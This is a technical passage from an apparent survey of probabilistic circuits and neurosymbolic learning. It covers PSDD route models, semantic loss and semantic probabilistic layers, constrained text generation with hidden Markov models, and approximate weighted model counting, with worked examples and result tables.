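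To handle a map the size of a city district, they divided it into regions. One SDD represents the route from region to region, and each region has its own SDD for the roads inside it. A route may enter and leave each region only once, so a region with b roads across its border has at most about b² combinations of entry and exit, instead of the 2^b possible sets of border roads. The authors tried this on the area around San Francisco's Financial District, halving regions until each one compiled. They then multiplied all the parts into one PSDD with 62,933 nodes and 152,140 free parameters. They point out that this multiplication isn't guaranteed to be efficient.

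Dividing into regions makes the model approximate, because real routes that leave a region and later return to it get probability zero. The error is small if such routes are rare, and there is none if no region has more than two roads across its border.

After training on half of 87,032 taxi routes, the PSDD predicted the next road correctly 93.1 percent of the time on the other half, compared with 82.0 percent for a Markov model, which looks only at the last road taken. Part of this advantage arises because the PSDD also received the destination and the whole route so far.

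Yang, Liang and Meel (2023) replaced the PSDD with a probabilistic version of the OBDD[∧] in *Scalable Probabilistic Routes*. An OBDD[∧] is an OBDD with added AND nodes that split the formula into parts that share no variables. In theory, neither OBDD[∧]s nor SDDs are always smaller, but Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which OBDD[∧]s were smaller.

They also changed the encoding. Older encodings record each junction's position along the route, and the "absolute" encoding needs |V|² variables for |V| junctions. The new one has two variables per junction, one for whether the route visits it and one for whether the route starts or ends there. If the route makes no detours, the map determines the order of the junctions. The shorter formula also permits a route plus a separate closed loop elsewhere on the map, so the program deletes such loops after drawing a route. The table gives the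 diagram sizes in nodes, with a one-hour limit per compilation.

| Map | Absolute encoding | Compact encoding | New encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid | 99 | 771 | 31 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 1,500 | timeout | 146 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 31,768 | timeout | 2,368 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1,824,769 | timeout | 20,030 |
| Singapore, by region | timeout | timeout | 38,318 |

On the 5 × 5 grid, the new diagram is 91 times smaller. All three columns use the same type of diagram, so this gain comes from the encoding and doesn't show how a PSDD would have compared. The Singapore diagram covers a simplified map of regions rather than the full road network, which has 23,522 junctions. An ordinary shortest-path search fills in the streets.

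The gain in speed comes instead from drawing the whole route in one pass, whereas the older method chooses a route one step at a time and recalculates the probabilities after every step. In tests where both methods used the new diagram, the new method was about ten times as fast at the median. The older method timed out on 650 of 1,000 test trips and the new one on none. Among completed trips, the new method's routes contained a median of 31 percent of the junctions on the true route, compared with 16 percent for the older method. However, the trips were artificial, made by blocking the regions along the shortest path and taking the next shortest. The new method also took about 2,000 times as long as an ordinary routing library.

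### Splitting the constraint into modules

The map regions are a special case of a more general method. In *Conditional PSDDs*, Shen, Choi and Darwiche (2018) group variables into clusters and connect the clusters like the nodes of a Bayesian network. Each cluster has its own small PSDD, which depends on the values of the parent clusters. They call the whole model a structured Bayesian network.

Suppose a cluster contains the variables X and Y and has parents A and B. If A or B is true, at least one of X and Y must be true. If both parents are false, at least one of X and Y must be false. A conditional PSDD for this rule needs only two distributions over X and Y, although the parents have four combinations of values. Its vtree places the parents above the cluster, so the values of A and B select which distribution applies. The parameters inside the cluster are again ratios of counts, and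 the parents' part of the circuit has no parameters.

Shen and colleagues compared this method with a single PSDD on random networks of 100 variables with 16 values each. The single PSDD had 45,618 free parameters on average, and the conditional PSDDs had 648 in total. The conditional PSDDs also assigned higher likelihood to test data, especially with small training sets. The comparison favours the modular method because the data came from networks with exactly the independences it assumes.

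A constraint can be divided this way only if every combination of values for a cluster's parents leaves at least one option for the cluster. Rankings gain little from the division, since the positions open to the last item depend on where all the others went. Dividing a constraint also moves some of the computation from compilation to queries. A query about several clusters may require multiplying their PSDDs and summing out shared variables, and either step can produce a large circuit.

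### Faster use of finished circuits

Butz and colleagues make a compiled PSDD faster to train and query. The standard training program checks every top-level branch for each example, although only one applies. Their version looks up the right branch in a precomputed table. This reduced training time from 0.97 to 0.39 seconds for nine items and 10,000 rankings, but only from 248 to 217 seconds for 16 items and a million rankings.

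For queries, they split the circuit into blocks that several processor cores can evaluate at once. They also skip parts of the circuit that contain no query variables, since the values of those parts never change. On a circuit with 1.1 million nodes, compiled from a Bayesian network about wheat mildew, the parallel program took 8.8 milliseconds per query, compared with 13.8 for the established evaluator ACE. Queries about one set of 18 of the network's 35 variables need only 446,562 nodes and took 5.3 milliseconds.

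The parallel program was also faster than KLay on four of the five networks tested. On the largest, a circuit of 18 million nodes, KLay took 23 milliseconds and the parallel program took 70. The tests ran on a laptop with a modest graphics card, so KLay might do better on the hardware most laboratories use for training.

These speedups don't make the circuits smaller or the SDDs faster to compile, so they don't help with a 9 × 9 Sudoku board, which still has no PSDD.

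## Semantic loss and circuits in neural network training

A PSDD learns a single distribution over the permitted worlds from a table of examples. A neural network instead predicts a world for each input, such as a photograph or a map, and ordinary training does nothing to make the predictions satisfy the rules. Semantic loss adds the rules to training as a penalty, and compiling them into a circuit can make the penalty fast enough to compute at every training step.

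The semantic loss of a constraint α is, up to a constant factor, the negative logarithm of its weighted model count, with the network's outputs as the weights. In the course example it was −ln 0.81 ≈ 0.21. Training usually minimizes the ordinary loss on labeled examples plus w times the semantic loss, where w is chosen by trial and error.

Xu and colleagues derive this loss from axioms and prove that it is the only function that satisfies them all, up to a constant multiple. A stricter constraint must never have a lower loss than a looser one. A constraint on a single variable must have the same loss as an ordinary label for that variable. If two constraints share no variables, the loss for requiring both must be the sum of their losses. If two constraints can't both be true, the probability that either one holds must be the sum of the probabilities that correspond to their losses. Together,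 the axioms force these probabilities to follow the usual laws of probability.

The sum depends only on which worlds satisfy α, so formulas with the same meaning have the same loss, however they are written. Fuzzy logic, a popular alternative that needs less computation, lacks this property because it replaces each AND and OR in the text of the formula with arithmetic. If AND becomes multiplication and the network outputs 0.8 for P, the formula P has the value 0.8 but P ∧ P has the value 0.64, so stating a rule twice would change the training. Xu and colleagues also tried two fuzzy versions of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. One always had the value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, and neither gave the network anything to learn from.

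### Exactly one class

The exactly-one constraint has n satisfying worlds for n classes, so its count is

Σᵢ pᵢ · Π_{j≠i} (1 − pⱼ).

Each of the n terms is a product of n factors, which makes n(n − 1) multiplications. A circuit avoids repeating most of them by going through the classes in order and keeping two numbers: the probability N that no class so far is true, and the probability E that exactly one is. For the next class, with probability p, the updates are

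E ← E · (1 − p) + N · p and N ← N · (1 − p).

With outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first class gives E = 0.7 and N = 0.3. After the second, E = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 and N = 0.24. After the third, E = 0.558 + 0.024 = 0.582, the same as the direct sum. The addition is deterministic because the new class is false in one input and true in the other. Each class takes a constant amount of work, so the number of multiplications falls from O(n²) to O(n). The difference hardly matters for ten classes (26 instead of 90), but it is large for 1,000 (2,996 instead of 999,000).

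The loss in this example is 0.54. If the network output 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 instead, the loss would be only 0.04, whichever class was correct. The loss is therefore lower for confident predictions and needs no label, so training can use unlabeled images. Xu and colleagues tested this on three image collections with ten classes each, keeping the labels of only a few training images. They compared the results with ladder networks, then one of the best methods for such data.

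| Dataset | Labeled images | Accuracy without semantic loss | With semantic loss | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 78.46% | 98.38% | 98.94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 69.45% | 86.74% | 81.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.13% | 81.79% | 79.60% |

The CIFAR-10 result comes from a single run. On MNIST, a standard penalty on uncertain predictions, which involves no logic, reached 96.27 percent accuracy, about nine tenths of the improvement that semantic loss gave. When all the images had labels, semantic loss made almost no difference.

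### Paths and rankings

The experiments on paths and rankings made fuller use of the logic. In the path experiment, the network received a 4 × 4 grid with a third of its edges removed, plus a start and a destination, and had to mark the edges of the shortest path. The 1,600 examples were split 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. In the ranking experiment, the network received a person's ranking of six types of sushi and had to predict their ranking of four others. The data came from 5,000 people. The networks were deliberately simple, with 50 units per layer for paths and 25 for rankings.

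| Task | Training | Fully correct | Single outputs correct | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | ordinary | 5.62% | 85.91% | 6.99% |
| Shortest path | with semantic loss | 28.51% | 83.14% | 69.89% |
| Sushi ranking | ordinary | 1.01% | 75.78% | 2.72% |
| Sushi ranking | with semantic loss | 13.59% | 72.43% | 55.28% |

Without the constraint, the networks got most single outputs right but almost never produced a valid path or ranking. Semantic loss slightly lowered the accuracy of single outputs and made complete answers far more common.

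These experiments show that the loss can help, but they provide little evidence about circuits because the constraints were so small. For comparison, the last row of the next table shows results from a larger task described below.

| Constraint | Network outputs | Valid worlds |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten classes | 10 | 10 |
| Ranking of four items | 16 | 24 |
| Path between opposite corners, 4 × 4 grid | 24 | 184 |
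| Path between opposite corners, 12 × 12 grid | 264 | 1.8 × 10^29 |

A program could compute the sushi loss by listing 24 rankings. Ledaguenel and colleagues point out that most papers in the field use test problems of this size, where complexity doesn't yet matter. Real classification tasks can be much larger. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, or up to 1,860 with their parent categories, and iNaturalist has 5,089.

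### Larger grids and label hierarchies

A circuit can stay small even with thousands of classes. In a label hierarchy, the rules have the form "a cat is an animal", so an image with the label "cat" must also have the label "animal". If every class has one parent, the formula has treewidth 1, so its circuit grows only linearly with the number of classes. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, compiled hierarchies for 12 datasets with between 56 and 4,130 classes.

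Paths were harder. The same researchers used 12 × 12 maps from the game Warcraft II, where the network must find the lowest-weight route between opposite corners. They allowed only paths with fewer than 29 edges, a limit taken from the training set. The shortest possible route has 22 edges, so the limit excludes any valid route with a long detour, including nearly all the paths in the table above.

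Even so, they give the circuit's size as 10^10. At one edge per nanosecond, one pass would take ten seconds, and at eight bytes per edge the circuit would fill 80 gigabytes. KLay's circuit for Warcraft paths had only 1.1 million nodes and took 1.59 milliseconds per batch. The two groups may have used different encodings, or the larger figure may count something other than edges. Either way, the time and memory a training step needs depend heavily on how the constraint was compiled.

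*Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) reports that exact semantic loss does not scale to large path, matching and Sudoku problems, some of which had no usable circuit. The paper's approximation took up to three seconds per training iteration on Warcraft maps and up to seven on 9 × 9 Sudoku. At those speeds, 10,000 iterations would take about 8 and 19 hours, respectively.

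Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that matching constraints, like rankings, have no compact decomposable circuits in general, so a better compiler wouldn't help with matchings. They also show that limits on the number of true labels do compile efficiently. The type of constraint is therefore a much better predictor of compilation difficulty than the number of outputs.

### Semantic probabilistic layers

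Semantic loss encourages valid outputs but can't guarantee them. On the Warcraft maps, it raised the share of valid paths only from 56.9 to 61.2 percent. Ahmed and colleagues therefore built the constraint into the network's last layer. Their semantic probabilistic layer gives a world y, for input x, the probability

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) · c(y).

Here q is a probabilistic circuit whose parameters come from the network, and c is the constraint circuit, which is 1 for permitted worlds and 0 for the rest. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If q consists of the four independent course probabilities from the earlier example, the probability of taking only Probability and AI is 0.16/0.81 ≈ 0.20, and every forbidden enrolment has probability 0.

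For a labeled example with the correct world y*, the training loss is

−ln p(y* | x) = −ln q(y* | x) + ln Z(x).

Semantic loss is −ln Z(x) when q is independent, so ln Z(x) appears here with the opposite sign. The network no longer has to move probability from forbidden to permitted worlds, because the layer discards the forbidden ones. It only has to make the correct world more probable than the other permitted ones.

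The guarantee requires computing Z for every example, which takes time at most proportional to the product of the sizes of q and c if they follow the same vtree. To reduce this computation for Warcraft, Ahmed and colleagues made q a mixture of two, four or eight independent distributions, which is compatible with any decomposable constraint circuit. Computing Z then takes one pass through the constraint circuit for each part of the mixture.

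The other design avoids the product by using only one circuit. The network supplies the branch probabilities of the constraint circuit, so the result resembles a PSDD with different parameters for every input. However, the network needs an output for every parameter. With 512 features and a million parameters, a single linear layer would have 512 million weights. A simple constraint may yield too few parameters, making the layer too inflexible. In that case, Ahmed and colleagues add copies of parts of the circuit. The copies overlap, which destroys determinism, so the program can only approximate the most probable world, though its answer always satisfies the constraint.

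The next table compares the methods. The first two tasks repeat the experiments by Xu and colleagues, with somewhat better results for semantic loss than they reported.

| Method | 4 × 4 paths: correct / valid | Sushi: correct / valid | Warcraft: correct / valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.6% / 7.0% | 1.0% / 2.7% | 55.0% / 56.9% |
| Semantic loss | 28.5% / 75.2% | 15.0% / 69.8% | 59.4% / 61.2% |
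| Semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6% / 100% | 20.8% / 100% | 78.2% / 100% |

Part of the advantage may come from using the circuit at test time. A network trained with semantic loss could also use its circuit to pick the most probable valid world, but the comparison doesn't include that option. The label hierarchies provide cleaner evidence. The competing method there, a network layer designed for hierarchies, also guarantees valid outputs, so validity can't explain any improvement over it. The new layer had significantly more fully correct answers on 11 of the 12 datasets and about the same number on the other. On images of diatoms, a type of microalgae, the share of fully correct answers rose from 48.2 to 58.7 percent.

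### The independence assumption

Semantic loss multiplies the network's outputs as if they were independent given the input. This reduces computation because the network needs n outputs instead of one for each of the 2^n worlds, and the program only has to insert them at the leaves of the constraint circuit.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that the assumption damages learning. Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. Suppose an image is so blurred that "only red", "only green" and "neither" are equally likely. Each lamp is then on with probability 1/3. If the network outputs these two probabilities, the loss treats them as independent and gives the forbidden combination probability 1/9. The loss is

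−ln(1 − p(red) · p(green)),

which is zero only if at least one of the two probabilities is zero. Training therefore pushes the network to be certain that one particular lamp is off, although the image gives no reason to choose it.

They prove that this happens with every constraint that isn't always true. The loss is zero only if the outputs that are exactly 0 or 1 guarantee the constraint, whatever the other variables are. The course example has four minimal ways to do this: the student takes Probability and AI, takes Probability and Logic, takes Probability but not Knowledge Representation, or takes Logic but not AI. A network with zero loss must therefore be certain about at least two courses, even for a student whose plans are unclear.

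The solutions can also be cut off from each other. In MNIST addition, six pairs of digits sum to 13, and each pair is a separate minimum of the loss. A network that has settled on 4 + 9 can't move gradually to 5 + 8 without first increasing the loss. If the network could represent any distribution over worlds, it could shift probability from one pair to the other at no cost, and the loss would be convex in those probabilities. (It would still not be convex in the network's weights.)

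More flexible distributions only partly solve the problem. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a distribution with a separate parameter for each of the four traffic-light worlds, and it still tended towards certainty even though it could express uncertainty. Mixtures of independent distributions also help, and two components are enough to connect all the minima, but representing every possible kind of uncertainty can take exponentially many.

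### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that the outputs stop being independent once we condition on the constraint. If each lamp has probability 1/2, removing the forbidden world leaves the other three with 1/3 each, which is the right answer for the blurred image. van Krieken and colleagues accept this but point out that semantic loss doesn't train this conditional distribution. At 1/2 and 1/2 the loss is −ln 0.75 ≈ 0.29, above its minimum of zero, so training moves the probabilities away from the right answer. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to a semantic probabilistic layer, because its training optimizes the conditional distribution directly.

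Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) instead blame the missing negative examples in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They represented each lamp by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained one network per lamp on 3,200 pairs of images. The only label was whether the pair obeyed the rule. When the training data included pairs that broke the rule, both networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly. Without those pairs, the networks classified both lamps as off for every input, even when both were on.

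The negative examples matter because a pair that breaks the rule has the loss −ln(p(red) · p(green)), which is small only if both networks assign a high probability to a lit lamp. After this training, p(red) is also high when red is lit in a pair that obeys the rule, so the loss for that pair is small only if p(green) is low. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also tried a single network with one output for each of the four worlds. Although this network is more expressive, it gave most of the probability to the same permitted world for every valid input, because the labels never distinguish the three permitted worlds.

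The experiment shows that independence alone doesn't ruin learning. It doesn't refute the theorem, because each clear image has only one correct reading, so the network has no uncertainty to represent. Many tasks also have no negative examples, since every labeled path or ranking is valid. In those tasks, the ordinary loss on labeled data keeps the network from collapsing to a trivial answer. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires make a similar point about semi-supervised learning, where semantic loss only supplements the main loss.

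Marra and colleagues (2026) call independence a modelling choice rather than a requirement of the field. Rules can create dependent facts from independent choices. For the traffic light, the network can predict two independent variables: s, which turns on red, and t, which turns on green if s is false. With probabilities 1/3 for s and 1/2 for t, "only red", "only green" and "neither" each have probability 1/3, and the forbidden world can't occur. But someone has to design these variables, and for a complicated constraint that amounts to building a circuit. Marra and colleagues agree that the results on uncertainty still apply wherever a system multiplies separate predictions.

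Neither side's remedy ensures that the network gives symbols their intended meaning. Marra and colleagues describe a version of MNIST addition in which the only information is that the first two digits sum to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0, and its loss would be zero even if a circuit computed it exactly.

### Constraining text

The independence assumption doesn't hold for language models, because each word depends on the words before it. A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Suppose a sentence has to contain the word "winter". Choosing the next token correctly requires the probability that the finished sentence will contain "winter", summed over all continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 continuations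 of 20 tokens, and the language model has no circuit for summing their probabilities.

In 2023 Honghua Zhang, Meihua Dang, Nanyun Peng and Guy Van den Broeck got around this with a second, simpler model. Their system, GeLaTo, trains a hidden Markov model on text sampled from the language model. A hidden Markov model is a probabilistic circuit, so the program can calculate exactly how likely its continuations are to satisfy a constraint α. It then chooses the next token with probability proportional to

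p_LM(token | text so far) · p_HMM(α | text so far, token).

Suppose the language model gives "the" probability 0.6 and "a" 0.4, and the hidden Markov model estimates that the sentence will contain "winter" with probability 0.1 after "the" and 0.3 after "a". The products are 0.06 and 0.12, so the program now picks "a" two thirds of the time. A token that makes the constraint impossible has a product of 0, so the finished text always satisfies the constraint, though it may read worse if the hidden Markov model estimates the other probabilities badly.

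Many systems that generate text in a fixed format use only the last part of this idea and block tokens that can't lead to a valid result. In the example, blocking would change nothing, since both words can still lead to "winter". The program might delay "winter" until the last possible position and force it in where it doesn't fit.

A successor from 2024, Ctrl-G, accepts any constraint that a finite automaton can check. Such an automaton reads the text one token at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Combining it with the hidden Markov model means multiplying two circuits that share a vtree, which splits off one token at a time. If the automaton has m transitions, the Markov model has h hidden states and n tokens remain, the calculation takes time at most proportional to n · m · h². A new constraint doesn't require retraining the language model. In a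 human evaluation of text editing, a 7-billion-parameter model with Ctrl-G satisfied the constraints over 30 percent more often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the guarantee that the output satisfies the constraint doesn't depend on how good the language model is.

TRACE, published in 2025 by Gwen Yidou-Weng, Benjie Wang and Van den Broeck, extends the method to properties without a strict definition, such as whether a text is toxic. A small classifier scores the tokens, and the hidden Markov model supplies the expected score of the continuations. According to the paper, this adds only about 10 percent to generation time. Because the classifier only estimates toxicity, TRACE cannot guarantee that the text will be non-toxic.

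Marra and colleagues cite related work from programming languages research, including ChopChop, a 2026 framework that enforces rules on the meaning of generated code as well as its grammar. They also note that guaranteeing that a model follows rules when it is used can require much more computation than giving it a rough signal during training.

For text too, the computation needed depends on how much information must be stored to check the constraint. An automaton that checks for one keyword needs two states, "not yet seen" and "seen" (slightly more if the keyword consists of several tokens). If a text must contain k keywords in any order, the automaton has to track which have already appeared, so it needs at least 2^k states, which is 1,024 for ten keywords and more than a million for 20. Ranking circuits grow for the same reason.

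## Approximations when the exact circuit does not fit

When a circuit is too large to build, the simplest way to estimate the WMC is to draw random worlds and count how many satisfy the constraint. To draw a world, the program sets each variable to true with the probability that the network outputs for it, and to false otherwise. The share of draws that satisfy the constraint is an unbiased estimate of the WMC, meaning that it is right on average. With the network's outputs from the course example, about 81 of every 100 draws are legal enrolments.

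### Why sampling fails early in training

The number of draws needed for a given relative error is proportional to 1/WMC. Leaving out a constant factor, an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ takes

ln(2/δ) / (ε² · WMC)

draws. For an error of 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, that is about 455 draws in the course example. In four-digit MNIST addition, an untrained network gives the label 3916 a probability of about 0.00004. The same accuracy then takes more than nine million draws, although only 3,917 digit worlds have that sum.

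REINFORCE, the usual way to get a gradient from such draws, uses only the draws that satisfy the constraint. Each one pushes the network towards making that world more probable. If no draw satisfies the constraint, the estimated gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. With an untrained network and the label 3916, this happens in about two thirds of batches of 10,000 draws.

Sampled gradient estimates become more accurate as the network improves. Maene and colleagues trained a network on four-digit addition with exact gradients and also computed the REINFORCE estimate at every step. The estimates were useless at first, but after about 700 steps they approximated the exact gradients well. By then the network was confident about most digits, so a large share of the samples gave the right sum. However, the network had been trained to that point with exact gradients, which aren't available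 to a user who has to rely on sampling.

That point is also further away in longer problems. If the network gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9, it gives the correct reading of eight images a probability of 0.43. For the 200 images in a sum of two 100-digit numbers, the probability is 7 × 10^−10. Maene and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, sampling is efficient only if the network is already right about all but a constant number of variables, however many variables the problem has, so labeling some of the images individually doesn't remove the problem.

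### Sampling only satisfying worlds

Maene and colleagues propose an estimator, WeightME, that samples only satisfying worlds, each with probability proportional to its weight. To estimate the derivative of ln WMC for a variable x, it assigns each sampled world the value 1/w(x) if x is true and −1/w(¬x) if x is false, then averages these values.

In the course example, enrolments that include Probability carry 94 percent of the total weight of the legal enrolments. The average for that course is therefore 0.938/0.8 − 0.062/0.2 ≈ 0.86, which matches the exact value, 0.70/0.81. Every draw contributes to the estimates for all four courses.

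The number of draws needed now depends on how much the constraint changes a variable's probability, and no longer on the WMC or the size of the formula. The rules raise Probability from 0.80 to 0.94 but lower AI only from 0.500 to 0.494, so AI needs about 500 times as many draws for the same relative accuracy. This matters little in practice because AI's gradient is close to zero. WeightME is least noisy when the weights are near 1/2, as they usually are at the start of training, so it complements ordinary sampling, which works best near 0 and 1.

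But drawing satisfying worlds with exactly the right probabilities is as hard as exact counting. Approximate samplers with guarantees need only a logarithmic number of SAT calls, as approximate counters do. For their experiments, Maene and colleagues chose CMSGen, a faster sampler whose output passes statistical tests but has no proven accuracy.

A cruder option is to keep only the k most probable ways of satisfying the constraint. With k = 4, the course example gives 0.64 instead of 0.81. This can work well late in training, when a few worlds have most of the weight. An untrained network gives all 3,917 readings of the label 3916 the same probability, so the choice of which 100 to keep is arbitrary and ignores 97 percent of the sum.

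### Treating clauses as independent

The fastest approximation needs no search at all. It calculates the probability of each clause separately and multiplies the results, as if the clauses shared no variables. For the course rules, this gives

| Clause | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| P ∨ L | 1 − 0.2 · 0.5 | 0.90 |
| ¬A ∨ P | 1 − 0.5 · 0.2 | 0.90 |
| ¬K ∨ A ∨ L | 1 − 0.2 · 0.5 · 0.5 | 0.95 |

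and the product is 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.7695, compared with the true 0.81. The estimate is too low mainly because P appears in the first two clauses. A student who takes Probability satisfies both, so the two clauses hold together more often than the product assumes. (This assumption is separate from the one that the network's outputs are independent, which the exact 0.81 also makes.) Fuzzy logic with multiplication for AND does the same calculation.

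The approximate gradient is also easy to compute by hand.

| Variable | Exact derivative of ln WMC | Independence approximation |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| K | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| P | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| A | −0.02 | −0.12 |

All four signs are right. The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is 0.996, so a training step would move in almost exactly the right direction.

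On other constraints the estimate can be off by many orders of magnitude, and the error depends on how the constraint is written. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* computes the estimate for a 4 × 4 Sudoku, which has 288 valid boards. With one four-valued variable per cell, there are 56 rules of the form "these two cells differ", and each holds for 3/4 of random fillings. The estimated number of boards is 4^16 · (3/4)^56 ≈ 433, which is about 50% too high. In one-hot form, the same constraint has 64 variables and 336 clauses, and the estimate is 7 × 10^−22, which is too low by a factor of about 4 × 10^23.

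### A benchmark for approximate gradients

In the tests where D4 outlasted the approximate methods, Maene and colleagues also measured how closely each method's gradients matched the exact ones. They used the 274 competition formulas and ROAD-R, an easier set of 100 problems with rules for recognising objects in road scenes. They set the weights to random values around 1/2, as at the start of training. The table gives the average cosine similarity.

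| Method | 2021 (120 formulas) | 2022 (93) | 2023 (61) | ROAD-R (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 draws | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Satisfying worlds drawn uniformly | timeout | 0.58 | timeout | 0.95 |
| 100 terms chosen to cover the most weight | timeout | timeout | timeout | 0.69 |
| Independence approximation | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
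| REINFORCE, 10,000 draws | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

"Timeout" means that a method exceeded the five-minute limit on at least one formula in the set. Gumbel-Softmax replaces random true-or-false draws with values between true and false so it can differentiate through them. In these tests it used fuzzy logic to score the values, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the independence approximation. REINFORCE almost never drew a world that satisfied the formula.

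WeightME gave the best gradients on every set. The table shows no timeout for it, but the paper's text lists it among the NP-hard methods that didn't finish every formula. The independence approximation took far less time, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 means an angle of about 53 degrees between the two gradients.

A poor first step need not ruin training, so Maene and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the polynomial-time methods could raise the WMC. They chose 33 competition formulas that exact solvers handle easily, each with fewer than 1,000 variables, and allowed up to 10,000 steps. None of the methods succeeded consistently, and fixing some variables through direct supervision didn't help. Competition formulas may be unusually hard to optimise, and Maene and colleagues caution that the results might not carry over to all neurosymbolic tasks.

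### Compiling the most dependent clauses together

Semantic strengthening, an approximation Ahmed and colleagues used for Warcraft maps and Sudoku, improves on the independence approximation where it is least accurate. It measures how strongly the clauses in each pair depend on each other, compiles the most dependent ones into joint circuits, and multiplies the probabilities of the resulting groups.

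For the course rules, the first two clauses are the most dependent pair. Together they require the student to take Probability, or else to take Logic without AI. The probability of this is 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.85, and multiplying by 0.95 for the third clause gives 0.8075. One small circuit for the pair reduces the error from 5 percent to 0.3 percent.

Comparing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of the number of clauses. The one-hot 9 × 9 Sudoku has 10,287 clauses, or about 53 million pairs. In the benchmark by Maene and colleagues, semantic strengthening timed out on all three competition sets. On ROAD-R its cosine similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the plain independence approximation, so accounting for some dependencies doesn't guarantee a better gradient.

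### Lower and upper bounds from an unfinished search

A top-down compiler that runs out of time can still give bounds on the WMC. Suppose it stops after compiling the branch of the course rules in which the student takes Logic. It has found legal enrolments with a total weight of 0.45 and forbidden ones with a total weight of 0.05, so the WMC must be at least 0.45 and at most 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

Most compilers would keep only the worlds that satisfy the formula. *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* (Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen, 2025) builds a second circuit from the forbidden worlds, which gives the upper bound. Both circuits come from the same search. Building them added little to the search time for most formulas, though a few took up to 40 percent longer.

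They show why one bound isn't enough with the formula (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) and the weights 0.99, 0.5 and 0.65. After a partial search, the bounds are 0.6485 and 0.6535, and the true count is 0.65175. The lower bound is within 1 percent of the true count, but its derivative for x₁ is +0.15 and the true derivative is −0.175, so training on the lower bound would move x₁ in the wrong direction. The worlds missing from the circuit all have x₁ false, which has probability 0.01, so they hardly affect the count. But the derivative compares the counts with x₁ true and x₁ false, so the missing worlds change it a lot.

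The upper bound's derivative is −0.35, and averaging it with the lower bound's 0.15 gives −0.10, which has the right sign. Dierckx and colleagues prove that the true derivative lies in an interval computable from the two circuits. In this example the interval runs from −0.35 to 0.15, so the theorem alone doesn't determine the sign.

Their experiments learned the parameters of three Bayesian networks from desired probabilities. The table gives the average error on test queries, where lower is better. Partial compilation had 150 seconds per query. The comparison with exact circuits left out every query that didn't compile within ten minutes.

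| Circuits used | Munin | Pigs | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| Exact, where available | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Lower bound | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Upper bound | 0.078 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Both bounds | 0.072 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Training with partial circuits for all queries worked better than training with exact circuits for only the easy ones. Using both bounds worked best on two networks, although on Water the upper bound alone was almost as good. On Munin, the lower bound alone was far better. Training with both circuits takes longer, and on Munin it ran for about an hour, apparently until it reached a time limit, so it may not have converged.

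### Searching separately for each example

A program can also use such bounds without building a circuit. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025) introduced DPNL, the exact search that fixes one digit at a time and stops as soon as the result is settled. DPNL checks this with an "oracle", a subroutine that takes the values fixed so far and returns "always", "never" or "undecided" for the desired result. A simple oracle runs the program and returns "undecided" if the program needs a value that hasn't been fixed yet. A logic solver can settle more cases early, but each call takes longer.

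On two-digit addition, the 2025 version took 0.01 seconds per example and DeepProbLog took 0.48. DeepProbLog didn't finish on three-digit addition, while DPNL reached four digits. The column-by-column calculation is much faster for addition, but it requires insight into the structure of the task, which DPNL doesn't.

ApproxDPNL stops the search early. In the course example, suppose it has finished the branch with Logic and continues with students who don't take it. Those without Probability break the rules, which removes 0.10 from the upper bound. Those who take Probability and AI obey them, which adds 0.20 to the lower bound. The WMC now lies between 0.65 and 0.85. ApproxDPNL returns the geometric mean, √(0.65 · 0.85) ≈ 0.74. The true value can differ from it by a factor of at most √(0.85/0.65) ≈ 1.14, which gives the guarantee on relative error that the loss requires.

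In their 2026 tests, Valentin and colleagues found that a time limit per example reduced the reasoning time for four-digit addition from 6.1 to 0.27 seconds, while accuracy stayed at 83 percent. But accuracy fell when the limit was too short. When the network had to decide whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku was valid, accuracy was near chance at 0.06 seconds per board, 82 percent at 0.07 and 88 percent at 0.08, and longer limits helped little. On 9 × 9 boards, exact search timed out, but the time-limited version reached 76 percent with a digit classifier trained in advance, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

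### Compressing the constraint into a chain of matrices

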